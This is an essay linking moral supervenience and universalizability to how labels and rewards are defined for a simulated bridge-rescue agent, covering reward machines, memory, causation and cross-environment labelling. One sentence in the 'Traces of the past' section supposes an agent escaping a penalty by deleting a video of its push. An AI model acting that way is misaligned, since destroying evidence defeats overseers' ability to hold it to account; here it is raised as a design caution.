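R. M. Hare held that a moral judgement cannot rest on an individual as such, so the base may not include anything that takes a proper name to state. Anyone who judges that Brenda may keep the wallet must judge the same of anyone else who is like Brenda in the relevant general ways and is similarly placed. Hare called this requirement *universalizability*, and often treated it as the same thing as supervenience. Samuel Clarke had already expressed the idea in 1705, when he wrote that if I judge it reasonable for someone else to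 do a thing for me, I thereby declare it reasonable for me to do it for them in a similar case.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the distinction in terms of *repeatable* properties, which different possible individuals can have. Being tall is repeatable, but being identical to the philosopher Emad Atiq is not, because only one individual could have that property. Atiq himself has argued that this distinction matters for moral supervenience. It seems plausible that the ethical supervenes on repeatable properties alone.

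One reason for the restriction is that including identities in the base makes comparisons between people pointless. Brenda and Sam could never match in the base, however similar they were, so no pair of verdicts about them could violate supervenience. Ridge makes the same point about position in space and time. If the base includes enough about where and when things are, any two things in one world will differ in the base, so a thesis that compares things within a world becomes trivially true. Ridge avoids this by comparing whole worlds, where the question is which worlds are really possible.

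Universalizability allows people to treat some people differently from others, provided the reason could apply to anyone. A father who rescues his own daughter before a stranger can give as his reason that she is the rescuer's child, since other people could have the same relation to a rescuer. He has to accept that another parent may do the same, even if his own daughter is then the stranger who has to wait. Similarly, a promise to Sam gives Sam a special claim, but anyone who had received such a promise would have the same claim. Hare does exclude a rule such as "rescue Sam first" if the only reason for it is that it's Sam.

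### A status for each person

The state of the bridge world already includes a status for each person. For an agent at position pos_a and *n* people, Dargasz writes it as

*S* = (pos_a, stat), where stat = (stat₁, stat₂, …, stat_*n*).

Each entry stat_*i* is a status vector, which can hold attributes of person *i* besides position and survival time. In the simulation, a person's position can also be a special value meaning "off the map".

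A simplified version is small enough to count by hand. Let the agent have 30 possible positions. There are two people, and each of them is absent, on the bridge or in the water, whatever the other person's status and wherever the agent is. Being in the water counts as drowning. That gives 3 × 3 = 9 combinations of statuses and 30 × 9 = 270 states. The labels depend only on the combination:

| | Second person absent | Second person on bridge | Second person in water |
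|---|---|---|---|
| **First person absent** | ∅ | {*B*} | {*D*} |
| **First person on bridge** | {*B*} | {*B*} | {*B*, *D*} |
| **First person in water** | {*D*} | {*B*, *D*} | {*D*} |

One cell contains ∅, three contain {*B*}, three contain {*D*} and two contain {*B*, *D*}. Multiplying each by the 30 agent positions gives 30 states with the label ∅, 90 with {*B*}, 90 with {*D*} and 60 with {*B*, *D*}, which add up to 270.

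The numbers 1 and 2 in this model work like proper names. They show who is who without describing anybody. The counterpart of universalizability is therefore that swapping the two indices must not change the labels, if the two people are otherwise alike:

*L*(pos_a, *x*, *y*) = *L*(pos_a, *y*, *x*) for every agent position and all statuses *x* and *y*.

Hattiangadi (2020), in *Moral supervenience*, states the philosophers' thesis in a form very close to this. The thesis is that if an isomorphism (a one-to-one matching that preserves structure) between two possible things preserves their natural properties, it also preserves their moral properties. Swapping the indices is a matching of this kind.

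The table passes the test because it is symmetrical about the diagonal from top left to bottom right. This follows from the definitions of *B* and *D*, which are true when *at least one* person is on the bridge or drowning, no matter which. Suppose the modeller instead wrote a *D* that is true only when the first person is in the water. The labels would still supervene on the state, but their base would include who each person is. The state with the first person in the water and the second absent would have the label {*D*}, while its mirror image, with the second person in the water and the first absent, would have ∅.

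The swap test excludes almost all labellings, whereas every labelling satisfies supervenience on the whole state. Swapping the two people pairs off the six combinations in which their statuses differ and leaves the other three unchanged. That leaves 6 × 30 = 180 independent choices of label set, so 4^180 of the 4^270 possible labellings pass. A labelling chosen uniformly at random would have a 1 in 4^90 chance of passing. Passing doesn't show that a labelling is good, since a function that returned ∅ for every state would also pass.

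The two people must also be otherwise alike, and the state may not record every difference between them. In Dargasz's simulation, a moving person's number determines their route. Persons 1 to 3 each cross the bridge that shares their number, and person 4 strolls along the lower shore. Swapping persons 3 and 4 leaves the truth of *B* and *D* unchanged, but it changes who is about to walk onto a bridge. A label such as "someone is about to step onto the bridge" could therefore change under a swap without any unfairness. The same would be true if person 1 were always a small child and the model recorded this only in the number. In both cases the modeller can add the route or the age to each person's status vector. Any difference that then remains in how *L* treats the two numbers is not based on any general feature.

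### Missing variables and unobserved ones

If the two people are still there but the state records only the agent's position, each of the 30 states stands for nine situations, and all four label sets occur among them. No labelling function can label all nine correctly. The most accurate option is to return {*B*} or {*D*} every time, which is correct in three of the nine.

Recording the status of only one of the two people is not enough. Including the first person's status gives 90 states, each of which still covers situations with different correct labels. If the first person is on the bridge, the correct label is {*B*} or {*B*, *D*}, depending on whether the second person is in the water. If the first person is absent, three labels are possible. The best available function is right in 150 of the 270 situations.

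When the state lacks a variable, the modeller should enlarge the state. More training or a better camera cannot help, because the model has nowhere to record the missing information. How much to add depends on which labels the modeller wants. Dargasz's simulation moves people to the same off-the-map position whether they have finished their walk or drowned. This does not affect *B* and *D*, which are false of them either way, but nobody could define "someone has drowned" from those positions. Because the missing information in this case is about the past, a modeller could also supply it by labelling histories instead of states.

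The state may need a variable that no label depends on, because the transition probabilities must depend only on the current state and action. If everyone drowns after a fixed number of steps, the time a person has left belongs in the state because it affects whether *D* will be true at the next step, even though it doesn't affect whether *D* is true now. Dargasz also offers a version in which a person in the water has the same chance of drowning at every step. That version doesn't need a timer, since how long someone has been in the water doesn't change how much longer they are likely to last.

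A different problem arises when the state contains a variable that the agent cannot observe. The standard model for this is a *partially observable* Markov decision process, or POMDP. It adds a set Ω of possible observations and a function *O* that gives the probability of each observation *o*, given the agent's action *a* and the resulting state *s*. The agent receives *o* and never sees *s* directly. Dargasz's simulation can restrict the agent's view to a window around itself, so a person may be drowning just outside it.

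In that case a correct labelling function exists, because *L* takes the state as its input and the person is in the state. *D* is true whether or not the agent can see anybody. The agent does not know the label, but it can make up for this by using better sensors, remembering earlier observations, or working with probabilities. Suppose the agent in the 270-state world can see that the bridge is empty but cannot see the water. Each person is then absent or in the water. If the four combinations are equally likely, the probability that *D* is true is 3/4, so an agent that treated *D* as false because it saw nobody would be wrong most of the time.

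Where the agent gets its labels also matters under partial observability. In Dargasz's algorithm, the agent's reasoning unit receives the labels from the environment, along with the state. If the simulation restricted the agent's view but still supplied *L*(*s*), the agent would learn that somebody was drowning without seeing them. A robot on a real bridge would have to infer *D* from what it could see and hear. An experiment that supplies correct labels therefore tests how the agent reasons about drowning people, but does not test whether it would notice them.

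The two problems can look the same to the agent, since in both it may receive identical inputs in two situations that require different labels. Telling them apart from data alone is a further problem, but a modeller who can inspect *S* only has to check whether it contains the variable. For example, Dargasz's simulated moral judge expects the agent to rescue people in the order they fell in. If both people are in the water in the 270-state model, the state does not determine who fell in first, so the modeller has to add something, such as the time each person has left. In Dargasz's full version with a fixed drowning time, the state does determine this, because the person with fewer steps left has been in the water longer. But the agent's observation omits the timer by default. The modeller can switch on an option that reveals it, or give the agent a memory so that it can track when it saw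 each person fall.

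## Labelling states, actions or histories

The order in which two people fell into the water is a fact about the past, and so is the way each of them came to fall. In the model with 270 states, two short histories both begin with the agent at the northern end of the bridge, one person on the bridge and the other absent. In both, the agent takes one step south. In the first history, the person is standing on the field that the agent steps onto, and the agent knocks them into the water. In the second, the person is farther along and slips off just as the agent sets out. Both histories end in the same state, with the agent on the bridge, one person in the water and the other absent, so *L* returns {*D*} both times.

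Suppose the agent did wrong in the first history but not in the second. Then the fact that it has done wrong does not supervene on the present state, and neither does the non-moral fact that it has pushed someone. This is consistent with moral supervenience, because the two situations have different pasts, and philosophers who compare whole possible worlds count the past as part of each world. But no labelling of these 270 states can be correct for both histories.

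### End-state and historical principles

Robert Nozick drew a related distinction in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). On an *end-state* principle, whether a distribution is just depends only on its structure, such as how equal it is. On a *historical* principle, it also depends on how people came to have what they have. If Brenda has ten coins and Sam has five, the distribution may be just on a historical principle if Sam gave Brenda the extra coins, and unjust if she stole them. On an end-state principle, it is either just in both cases or unjust in both.

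Nozick also pointed out that, on an end-state principle, a distribution in which Brenda has ten coins and Sam has five is exactly as just as the reverse. Such a principle therefore passes the swap test. A historical principle can pass it only if we swap the two people's pasts along with their holdings.

Promises have the same structure. Two evenings may be alike in every present respect that a model records, although on one of them the agent has promised to deliver Sam's package before midnight. Sam has a claim on the agent only on that evening. The difference between a promise and a push also matters for the model, because Sam's claim ends when the agent keeps the promise or Sam releases it, whereas nothing the agent does later can change the fact that it pushed somebody.

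Someone who accepts only end-state principles can keep labelling states. For example, a utilitarian asking which action will have the best future consequences may need to know about a push only because of its effects, such as an injury. Everyone else needs a remedy, and there are three obvious ones.

### Labels on steps

A modeller can label the step from one state to the next. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) use a labelling function *L*: *S* × *A* × *S* → 2^*AP*, which takes the state before an action, the action, and the state after it. A labelling of states is the special case in which the label depends only on the state after the action. Dargasz's moral reward also applies to steps, since it gives the penalty at the moment of the push.

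This is not yet enough in the 270-state model, because the two histories have the same first state, action and last state. The model records that a person is on the bridge but not where, so the modeller has to refine the state first. If the bridge has five fields, each person has seven possible statuses instead of three, and the model has 30 × 7 × 7 = 1,470 states. The agent's step onto an occupied field is then different from its step onto an empty one.

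Labelling only the state and the action, without the result, requires labels for 270 × 6 = 1,620 pairs instead of 270 × 6 × 270 = 437,400 triples. A pair is enough to label "the agent risks pushing someone", but not "the agent pushed someone" if the person might jump clear in time.

Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, extract all morally relevant information from such triples. Their example is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and can either wait for a delivery or take some from his neighbour Carla's house. A utilitarian theory assesses the triple by who dies in it, counting each death as −10. If Hal steals, the probability that only he dies is 0.15, that only Carla dies is 0.15, and that both die is 0.1, so the expected value is −1.5 − 1.5 − 2 = −5. A theory that forbids stealing can assess the same triple by its action, even when everyone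 survives.

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, give each moral theory its own function of this type, which they call *choice-worthiness* and write as *W*(*s*, *a*, *s′*). It represents how the theory ranks actions and their immediate outcomes, and it must be defined for every possible state and action. Ecoffet and Lehman note that many deontological theories, which judge acts by rules, treat causing harm as worse than failing to prevent it, while utilitarians often treat the two as equally wrong. In the bridge world, a theory that counts only harm might assign −1 to both falls, and a theory that forbids pushing might assign −1 to the push and 0 to the slip. An agent with 60 per cent confidence in the first theory and 40 per cent in the second would value the push at −1 and the slip at −0.6. These numbers are made up, and combining them this way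 requires the theories to share a scale. Ecoffet and Lehman doubt that such different theories do, and develop voting methods for cases without a shared scale.

A label on a step lasts only for that step. It can be used to penalise a push, but not to record that the agent still owes the person an apology ten steps later.

### Labels on whole histories

The second remedy is to make the history the input of the labelling function. Supervenience then holds with histories as the base, just as it held with states. The drawback is the number of inputs. In the 270-state model, there are up to 270 × 1,620 × 1,620 = 708,588,000 histories containing just two actions, though most of these sequences are impossible.

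A table of that size would be impractical to write, but one formula can cover many histories. *Linear temporal logic* (LTL) adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary propositions. The formula "always not *push*" is true of every history, of any length, in which the agent never pushes anybody.

A temporal logic formula can distinguish two histories only if their sequences of labels differ. With only the labels *B* and *D*, both of our histories are the sequence {*B*}, {*D*}, so no formula built from those labels can separate them. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) includes a general condition of this kind, that the labels must preserve enough of the history to determine the reward.

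Some formulas also remain undecided for as long as the agent is acting. Dargasz separates *safety properties*, which a finite stretch of history can irreparably violate, from *liveness properties*, which can still come true after any finite stretch. "The agent never pushes anyone" is a safety property. To illustrate liveness, Dargasz imagines people who cannot climb out of the water but never drown in it. The agent ought to pull them out eventually, but however long it waits, it has not definitely failed to do so. A label for "the agent has neglected its duty to rescue" could therefore not become true at any finite time.

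### Memory added to the state

The third remedy is to store the relevant part of the past in the present state. Let *m* be a bit that starts at 0, changes to 1 when the agent pushes someone and stays at 1 from then on. The new states are pairs (*s*, *m*), and the new labelling function is

*L′*(*s*, 0) = *L*(*s*) and *L′*(*s*, 1) = *L*(*s*) ∪ {*H*},

where *H* stands for "the agent has pushed someone". The first history now ends in (*s*, 1) and the second in (*s*, 0), so they can have different labels. There are 2 × 270 = 540 pairs, and the agent may be unable to reach all of them. For instance, suppose that people who have left the map never return and that anyone the agent rescues goes home. After a push, at least one person is then in the water or absent, so the 30 states with both people on the bridge cannot occur with *m* = 1. That leaves at most 510.

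*Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) uses a bit of this kind in a gambling example. An agent can take an apple or toss a coin for a holiday in Hawaii. The state has three true-or-false variables: whether the agent has an apple, whether it has gambled and whether it has won the holiday. Without the second variable, an agent that tossed the coin and lost would be back in the initial state, with no apple and no holiday, and a rule against gambling could not apply to it.

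One bit is enough for *H* but not for every obligation that a push might create. If the agent owes something to the particular person it pushed, the modeller needs a bit for each person, which gives up to 4 × 270 = 1,080 states. These bits should go into the people's status vectors, so that swapping two people also swaps their histories with the agent and the labelling can still pass the swap test.

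Something also has to set the bit. Toro Icarte and colleagues give the general construction, in which a finite automaton runs alongside the MDP. The automaton has a finite set *U* of memory states, a starting state *u*₀ and an update rule *δ*. When the environment moves from *s* to *s′* under action *a*, the automaton reads the label of that step and moves from *u* to *u′* = *δ*(*u*, *L*(*s*, *a*, *s′*)). If it also outputs rewards, it is a *reward machine*. The combined model, called the *product*, has pairs (*s*, *u*) as its states, and its transition probabilities are

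*P′*((*s′*, *u′*) | (*s*, *u*), *a*) = *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) if *u′* = *δ*(*u*, *L*(*s*, *a*, *s′*)), and 0 otherwise.

The next pair therefore depends only on the current pair and the action, as an MDP requires. In one of their examples, an agent has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. It may reach the office door with or without the coffee, and the reward for stepping inside differs between the two cases. The reward depends on history if the state is only the agent's position, but not if the state also includes the memory state.

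For the promise to Sam, an automaton needs three memory states:

| Memory state | Step label | Next memory state |
|---|---|---|
| no promise | agent promises | promise open |
| promise open | agent delivers, or Sam releases it | no promise |
| promise open | midnight passes | promise broken |
| promise broken | agent makes amends | no promise |

Any other label leaves the memory unchanged. The product with the 270 states has 810 pairs, and adding the push bit doubles that to 1,620. Each independent item of memory multiplies the total, so ten bits of memory would turn the original 270 states into as many as 276,480. Modellers who prefer formulas to hand-drawn automata can use software that translates several variants of LTL into reward machines. In *Omega-Regular Reward Machines*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2023) extend the approach to requirements on endless histories by combining reward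 machines with languages of infinite sequences.

### Facts that outgrow finite memory

A finite automaton can record whether the agent has pushed anyone, whether it has pushed at least three people, or whether its last encounter was a push or a rescue. It can't check whether the agent has rescued exactly as many people as it has pushed, if there is no limit on either number. Suppose an automaton with *k* memory states could do this. Among the histories with 0, 1, 2, …, *k* pushes, at least two would leave it in the same memory state, say those with 3 and 7 pushes. If three rescues then follow in each history, the automaton ends up in the same memory state both times and gives the same answer, but the numbers match only in the first.

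Toro Icarte and colleagues state the limit in terms of *regular expressions*, the patterns that finite automata can recognise. A reward machine can represent a history-dependent reward if the reward depends only on which patterns from a finite list the history fits. It cannot keep an exact count of visits to a state.

Such facts need a counter or a stack. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) gives the machine a stack, a memory from which it can read and remove only the top item. One example in the paper is search and rescue, where an agent has to return by retracing its safe route. The agent adds each move to the stack on the way out and undoes the moves from the top down on the way back. A machine with two counters is more powerful still and can compute anything a computer program can.

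In an episode of fixed length, every count has a maximum, so finite memory is always enough in principle. The agent can push at most 100 people in 100 steps, so a counter from 0 to 100 is enough, which gives 101 × 270 = 27,270 states. The number of possible stack contents grows much faster, reaching (4¹¹ − 1) / 3 = 1,398,101 for routes of up to ten moves in four directions, counting the empty stack. Varricchione and colleagues show that an agent sometimes needs to see only the top of the stack. To retrace a route, it only has to know which move to undo next, so there are five possibilities, one for each direction and one for an empty stack.

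### What rewards on the present cannot express

Without memory, a reward function that depends only on the present state and action cannot express some tasks. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) treat a task as a set of acceptable policies. A reward function expresses the task if those policies, and no others, have the highest value. They prove that for some environments and tasks no such reward function exists. One of their examples is an agent on a grid, whose state is its position and whose task is to "always move in the same direction". Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction, and no reward function on positions and moves gives exactly those four the highest value.

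Another of their examples has two states and two actions, and the agent must choose each action in exactly one state. A fairness requirement can have this form. Suppose an agent can give one person a lift every morning and one person every evening, and both Brenda and Sam want to go. Fairness allows the agent to take Brenda in the morning and Sam in the evening, or the other way round. If a reward function makes both arrangements optimal, then taking either person is optimal in the morning, and also in the evening. Taking Brenda both times is therefore optimal too, which the modeller wanted to rule out.

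A memory of who had the last lift solves the problem, because the agent can then get a reward for taking the other person. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023), in *Remembering to Be Fair*, argue that fairness in a series of decisions often depends on history in this way, and that we often need to assess it during the process, not only at the end. For the agent that must keep to one direction, five memory states are enough: one for "not yet moved" and one for each direction.

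These impossible tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no reward function that could express them. They also give a polynomial-time algorithm that decides whether a suitable reward exists for a given task and environment, and constructs one if it does.

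Whether a limit applies depends on what the reward is required to do. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show that for any policy that always picks the same action in the same state, some reward makes that policy optimal. A modeller could reward the agent for taking Brenda in the morning and Sam in the evening, but this would rule out the equally fair reverse. Skalse and Abate mostly use a higher standard, which requires the reward to rank all policies correctly, because agents in complex environments seldom find the best one. By that standard, a single reward can combine several goals only as a weighted sum. It generally cannot express "maximise the smaller of Brenda's and Sam's totals", or "deliver packages only as a tie-breaker between equally good rescue policies".

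They also discuss instructions about what is possible, such as "you should always be able to return to the start". In one fixed environment, whether the agent can return depends only on its state, so a modeller can work this out for each state and write a reward for the instruction. But in a second environment with the same states, a bridge might let the agent cross in only one direction, so no single reward on states and actions works for every environment.

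These results all concern rewards, but a labelling can be correct in every state even when no reward expresses the task. In the lift example, "it is morning" and "Brenda is waiting" may be accurate labels.

### Causing harm and letting it happen

So far we have assumed that we can tell when the agent has pushed someone. But suppose the person on the bridge loses their footing just as the agent steps onto their field, and would have fallen in anyway. Did the agent cause the fall?

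Herlau (2022) describes a case with the same structure in *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation*. Albert can camp at a safe spot, for a reward of 10, or at a more convenient spot where his fire will burn down the forest, for a reward of 20. A burnt forest gives a reward of −100. A pyromaniac will burn the forest down whatever Albert does, so the totals are −100 for not camping, −90 for camping safely and −80 for camping unsafely, and an agent that maximises reward will camp unsafely.

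Herlau wants to blame the agent only for harm that it causes. The obvious test is whether the fire would have happened without Albert, but this fails because the pyromaniac would have started one anyway. Herlau therefore uses a *structural causal model*, a set of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. Here the forest burns if Albert camps unsafely or the pyromaniac strikes. Roughly, something is an *actual cause* if changing it would change the outcome, where we may hold some other variables at values they did not in fact have. If we hold the pyromaniac inactive, the forest burns only if Albert camps unsafely, so unsafe camping counts as a cause. By the same reasoning, the pyromaniac's act and the agent's step onto the bridge also count as causes.

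The agent must also have some control over a cause to be blamed for it. Herlau measures control by how much the agent's action shortens the expected time until the event. Measuring it by probability would be misleading, because unsafe camping ends the episode before the pyromaniac appears, so Albert would seem to have prevented the arson. With full blame for unsafe camping and none for the pyromaniac, the totals become 0 for not camping, 10 for camping safely and −80 for camping unsafely. In Herlau's experiments on this example, the agent learned to avoid causing the fire.

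The method also needs memory. Each outside variable in the causal model starts at a default value, may change once during the episode, and then keeps its new value, just as the push bit *m* does. Herlau adds a principled way to decide which events the agent is responsible for, provided that somebody supplies the causal model and the link between its variables and the states.

It is less clear that this separates causing harm from letting it happen. Suppose a person has slipped into the water and the agent walks past. In a causal model where people in the water drown unless someone rescues them, a rescue would have changed the outcome, so the failure to rescue is an actual cause of the drowning. It also brings the drowning forward compared with a rescue, so the agent gets some blame. The definition excuses an agent from harms it could not affect, which are different from harms it allowed.

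The modeller can draw the other distinction by asking separately what caused the fall and what caused the death. The agent that walks past did not cause the fall. In one version of the bridge world, Dargasz separately counts the people the agent pushes into the water and the people who drown. A limit of 0 on pushes and 1 on drownings gives priority to avoiding direct harm. With limits of 0 on both, the agent might have no permissible action when a rescue requires a push. Neither pair of limits follows from the causal model.

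### Traces of the past

A critic may say that this extra memory only makes up for an incomplete description of the present. A push leaves bruises, wet clothes, a frightened witness and perhaps a video. If the state included all these traces, we could tell from it alone whether the agent had pushed anyone.

This works when no state can follow both a history with a push and a history without one. The condition is the same as the earlier one for a correct labelling, but applied to histories instead of situations.

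In Hal's case the condition holds for theft. Kolker and colleagues use separate states for Hal dying after waiting and Hal dying after taking Carla's insulin, so the state alone shows whether he stole. The condition also holds for every fact about the past in a tree-shaped model, where only one path leads to each state. Skalse and Abate point out that their limit on risk-averse rewards may not apply in such a model. But building the reward then requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and the same reward may lead to different behaviour elsewhere. A tree also needs a separate state for every history, so labelling its states takes as many labels as labelling histories directly.

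In classical mechanics, the exact positions and velocities of all particles fix the past as well as the future, so a complete physical state would meet the condition, but no modeller has one. A usable trace must be produced by every push and by nothing else, and the state must include it. It must also last, whereas bruises heal and witnesses forget. If the agent can delete a video of the push, it can escape any penalty that depends on the video. A memory bit outside the agent's control would stay at 1.

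A historical principle remains historical, rather than becoming an end-state one, even if the past leaves a perfect trace. If the agent owes the person an apology, it does so because it pushed them, not because of the bruise. The trace also guarantees the push only under certain laws and starting conditions. Bertrand Russell imagined a world that came into existence five minutes ago, with apparent memories of a much longer past. Such a world could contain the bruise, the witness and the video even though nobody had ever pushed anyone.

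## How widely the same labelling must hold

Russell's five-minute-old world shows that a link between two kinds of fact can hold in one world and fail in another. Similarly, a labelling function covers the states of only one environment. A modeller who has labelled one bridge will usually want to use the labels on the next, and whether that is safe depends on how widely the link between states and labels holds. Metaethicists face the same question about moral supervenience when they ask whether the thesis compares things only within a *possible world* (a complete way things could have been) or also between possible worlds.

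### Weak, strong and global supervenience

The standard definitions are:

- *Weak supervenience*: for every possible world *w* and all things *x* and *y* in *w*, if *x* and *y* are alike in all base respects, they are alike in all moral respects.
- *Strong supervenience*: for all possible worlds *w* and *w′*, every *x* in *w* and every *y* in *w′*, if *x* and *y* are alike in all base respects, they are alike in all moral respects.
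- *Global supervenience*: for all possible worlds *w* and *w′*, if *w* and *w′* have the same overall pattern of base properties, they have the same overall pattern of moral properties.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference between weak and strong supervenience with two sorts of world. In "utilitarian" worlds, an act is right exactly when it maximises happiness. In "Kantian" worlds, it is right exactly when it satisfies Kant's categorical imperative. Weak supervenience allows both sorts to be possible, because matching acts within any one world have the same moral status. Strong supervenience rules out this combination, because an act could be right in a utilitarian world while a matching act was wrong in a Kantian one.

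Strong supervenience entails weak supervenience, because *w* and *w′* may be the same world. It also entails global supervenience, because if the things in two worlds can be paired one to one so that each pair has the same base properties, each pair must also have the same moral properties. Weak supervenience entails neither of the others.

Philosophers have disagreed about whether global supervenience entails strong supervenience. Kim claimed in 1984 that they were the same thesis, but later withdrew the claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's general entry on supervenience gives Paull and Sider's counterexample to the entailment, which we can adapt to the river case. Suppose the base contains just two properties, being in the water and holding a rope. In one world, Ann is in the water and Ben is on the bank with a rope. In another, Cal is in the water and nobody else exists. Ann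 and Cal have the same base properties, but only Ann has the property of being in the water while somebody else holds a rope. Strong supervenience therefore fails for this property. Global supervenience holds, because the full list of who is in the water and who has a rope settles who has the property.

Moral properties often depend on relations to other people in this way. Ben can wrong Ann by keeping the rope to himself, but nobody is there to wrong Cal. Global supervenience holds here without strong supervenience only because the base leaves out such relations. If the base includes every relational property built from its members, a suitably strict version of global supervenience entails strong supervenience. The entailment also holds if the base and the supervening properties are all intrinsic. Philosophers who follow Hare and hold a person's circumstances fixed can therefore treat the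 two theses as nearly interchangeable.

The strict version matters because "the same overall pattern" is ambiguous. Suppose two physically identical worlds each contain exactly one wrong act, but it is the embezzlement in one and the purchase of a sandwich in the other. On a loose reading, the two worlds have the same moral pattern. *Strong global* supervenience rules out such a pair by requiring that every one-to-one matching of two worlds' inhabitants that preserves base properties also preserves moral ones. It also entails weak supervenience. If two people in one world are alike in their base properties, swapping them preserves those properties, so they must be alike morally.

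### The same state on two bridges

To apply these definitions to models, let an environment play the part of a possible world, and let its states be the things we compare. Take the model with 270 states and add a label *K* for "pushing past is permitted". One bridge crosses a warm pond that comes up to people's waists, and another crosses a deep, icy river. The agent is carrying urgent medicine. The modeller judges that a ducking in the pond is an acceptable price for speed and that a plunge into the river is not. Both environments contain a state *s* in which somebody is standing on the bridge in front of the agent, and the modeller labels it

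*L*_pond(*s*) = {*B*, *K*} and *L*_river(*s*) = {*B*}.

Each labelling is a function on its own environment, which is all that weak supervenience requires. Strong supervenience requires a single function on the 270 states that is correct for both environments, and none exists because the two labellings differ on *s*. For *K* alone, each environment has 2^270 possible labellings, so there are 2^540 possible pairs. Weak supervenience allows all of these pairs, but strong supervenience allows only the 2^270 in which the two labellings are identical.

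Global supervenience also fails, because the two environments have exactly the same states but different patterns of labels. If the river model had one extra state, such as one with a person clinging to a raft, the environments would no longer match as wholes, and the pair would be compatible with global supervenience however much their labels differed.

None of this is evidence against strong *moral* supervenience, since the pond and the river differ in depth and temperature. The state omits these differences, and the modeller can fix that by adding a variable for the water. The enlarged model has 540 states and one labelling function. But the new variable has to describe the water. If it only named the environment, the modeller could merge any two labellings into one function, even two that differed for no reason.

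A modeller who copies the pond's labels to a new bridge assumes that

*L*_new(*s*) = *L*_pond(*s*) for every state *s* that the two environments share.

Weak supervenience does not support this assumption, because it is compatible with any pair of labellings. The modeller needs strong supervenience, but only across the environments in question, not every possible world. Descriptive labels may not carry over between environments either. In the 270-state model, being in the water counts as drowning, which is reasonable for the river but false of the pond, so *D* cannot be used unchanged in both.

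If the two bridges are real, weak moral supervenience is enough to compare them. Both belong to the actual world, so acts on them that match in every base respect must have the same moral status. But a simulated bridge may represent a situation that never occurs, so carrying verdicts from it to a real bridge requires a thesis that compares possible worlds.

Hare wrote in 1984 that he had meant his own supervenience claim only in the weak sense. Anyone who accepts only weak supervenience has to explain why matching acts can differ morally between worlds but never within one. Some cases of weak supervenience can be explained. For example, if two people in the same world have asserted exactly the same things, either both have asserted a truth or neither has. If they are in different worlds, one may have asserted a truth and the other not, because the facts they were talking about differ. It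 is much less clear what difference between worlds could explain the moral case, and Simon Blackburn based an argument against moral realism on the demand for an explanation.

### Kinds of necessity

How much a supervenience thesis rules out also depends on the kind of possibility it covers. Philosophers distinguish several kinds of necessity, although every one of the distinctions has its critics:

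| Necessity | What makes the claim true | Example |
|---|---|---|
| conceptual | the meanings of the words | All bachelors are unmarried |
| metaphysical | what the things in question are | Atoms of gold contain 79 protons |
| natural | the laws of nature | Nothing can travel faster than light |
| normative | the basic moral laws | Pain is bad |

The claim about gold seems to hold however different the world might have been, since nothing made of other atoms would be gold. But it is not true by definition, because people knew what "gold" meant long before anyone had heard of protons.

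A supervenience thesis can hold with natural necessity alone. For example, a metal's electrical conductivity covaries with its thermal conductivity by a law of physics. If that law could have been different, the covariation fails in some possible worlds. Most people who believe in moral supervenience want it to hold with a stronger necessity. Moore's defenders of objectivity did too, because they did not want goodness to vary with the laws of nature.

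The metaphysician Kit Fine treats normative necessity as a kind of its own. In a passage quoted in Schwarz's *Fine's Harmless Modal Pluralism*, Fine concludes that necessity has three distinct sources: the identity of things, the natural order and the normative order. He holds that none of the resulting kinds of necessity reduces to another.

Many philosophers say that moral supervenience is a conceptual truth, but it takes some care to say which conceptual truth it is. Write □ for "necessarily", *F* for a moral property and *G* for a base property. Another common way to state strong supervenience is then

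□ ∀*x* ∀*F* [*Fx* → ∃*G* (*Gx* & □ ∀*y* (*Gy* → *Fy*))].

The formula means that, necessarily, if anything has a moral property, it has some base property such that, necessarily, everything with that base property has the moral property. Removing the second □ gives weak supervenience. The full formula is slightly stronger than the comparison of pairs. For example, being both tall and rich supervenes on being tall and being rich when we compare pairs, but neither of those properties alone guarantees it. The two versions are equivalent once the base includes complex properties built from simpler ones.

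The *mixed* thesis takes the first box as conceptual necessity and the second as metaphysical necessity. Anyone who understands the word "wrong" can then know that something about the embezzlement guarantees its wrongness, but needs ethics to find out what it is. If both boxes meant conceptual necessity, a full non-moral description of a wrong act would conceptually entail that it was wrong, and anyone who understood the description but thought the act permissible would be confused about the meaning of a word. Few philosophers think moral questions are that easy to settle. Philosophers who distrust metaphysical necessity can instead claim that any two *conceptually* possible things that are alike in the base are alike morally.

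### The case for supervenience

Philosophers often assert moral supervenience without arguing for it, because it strikes them as obvious. One argument starts from particular cases. It seems impossible for the two embezzlements to differ morally if they share all their base properties, and the same seems true of two genocides, two broken promises or two minor insults. Each case gives us a necessary connection between a moral property and some base properties. Accepting one general thesis that covers all these connections is simpler than listing them separately.

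Joseph Raz doubted that the thesis explains much, because it does not identify the features that make an act wrong or guarantee that we can find them. He is right on both points, but the argument relies on the thesis only to unify the particular connections. Someone who rejects it has to deny some of those connections or accept them as a list with no unifying principle.

The unifying argument does not show why the thesis should cover other worlds as well as ours. For that, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian. Sidgwick observed that we have to accept an accidental element in the physical world. In modern terms, there may be no explanation for why the universe started in one condition and not another. But in matters of right and wrong, Sidgwick wrote, "we cannot admit a similar unexplained variation."

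This counts against stopping at weak supervenience. If utilitarianism were true in our world and false in another that matched it in every base respect, nothing would explain why happiness matters so much in ours but not in the other.

If someone tells you that one act was right and another wrong, and that the acts were exactly alike in all other respects, you will be puzzled. If they stick to it under questioning, you may start to think they don't know what "wrong" means. Hare took this as evidence that supervenience belongs to the meaning of moral words. We also seem to learn about supervenience by reflection alone, which supports the conceptual view.

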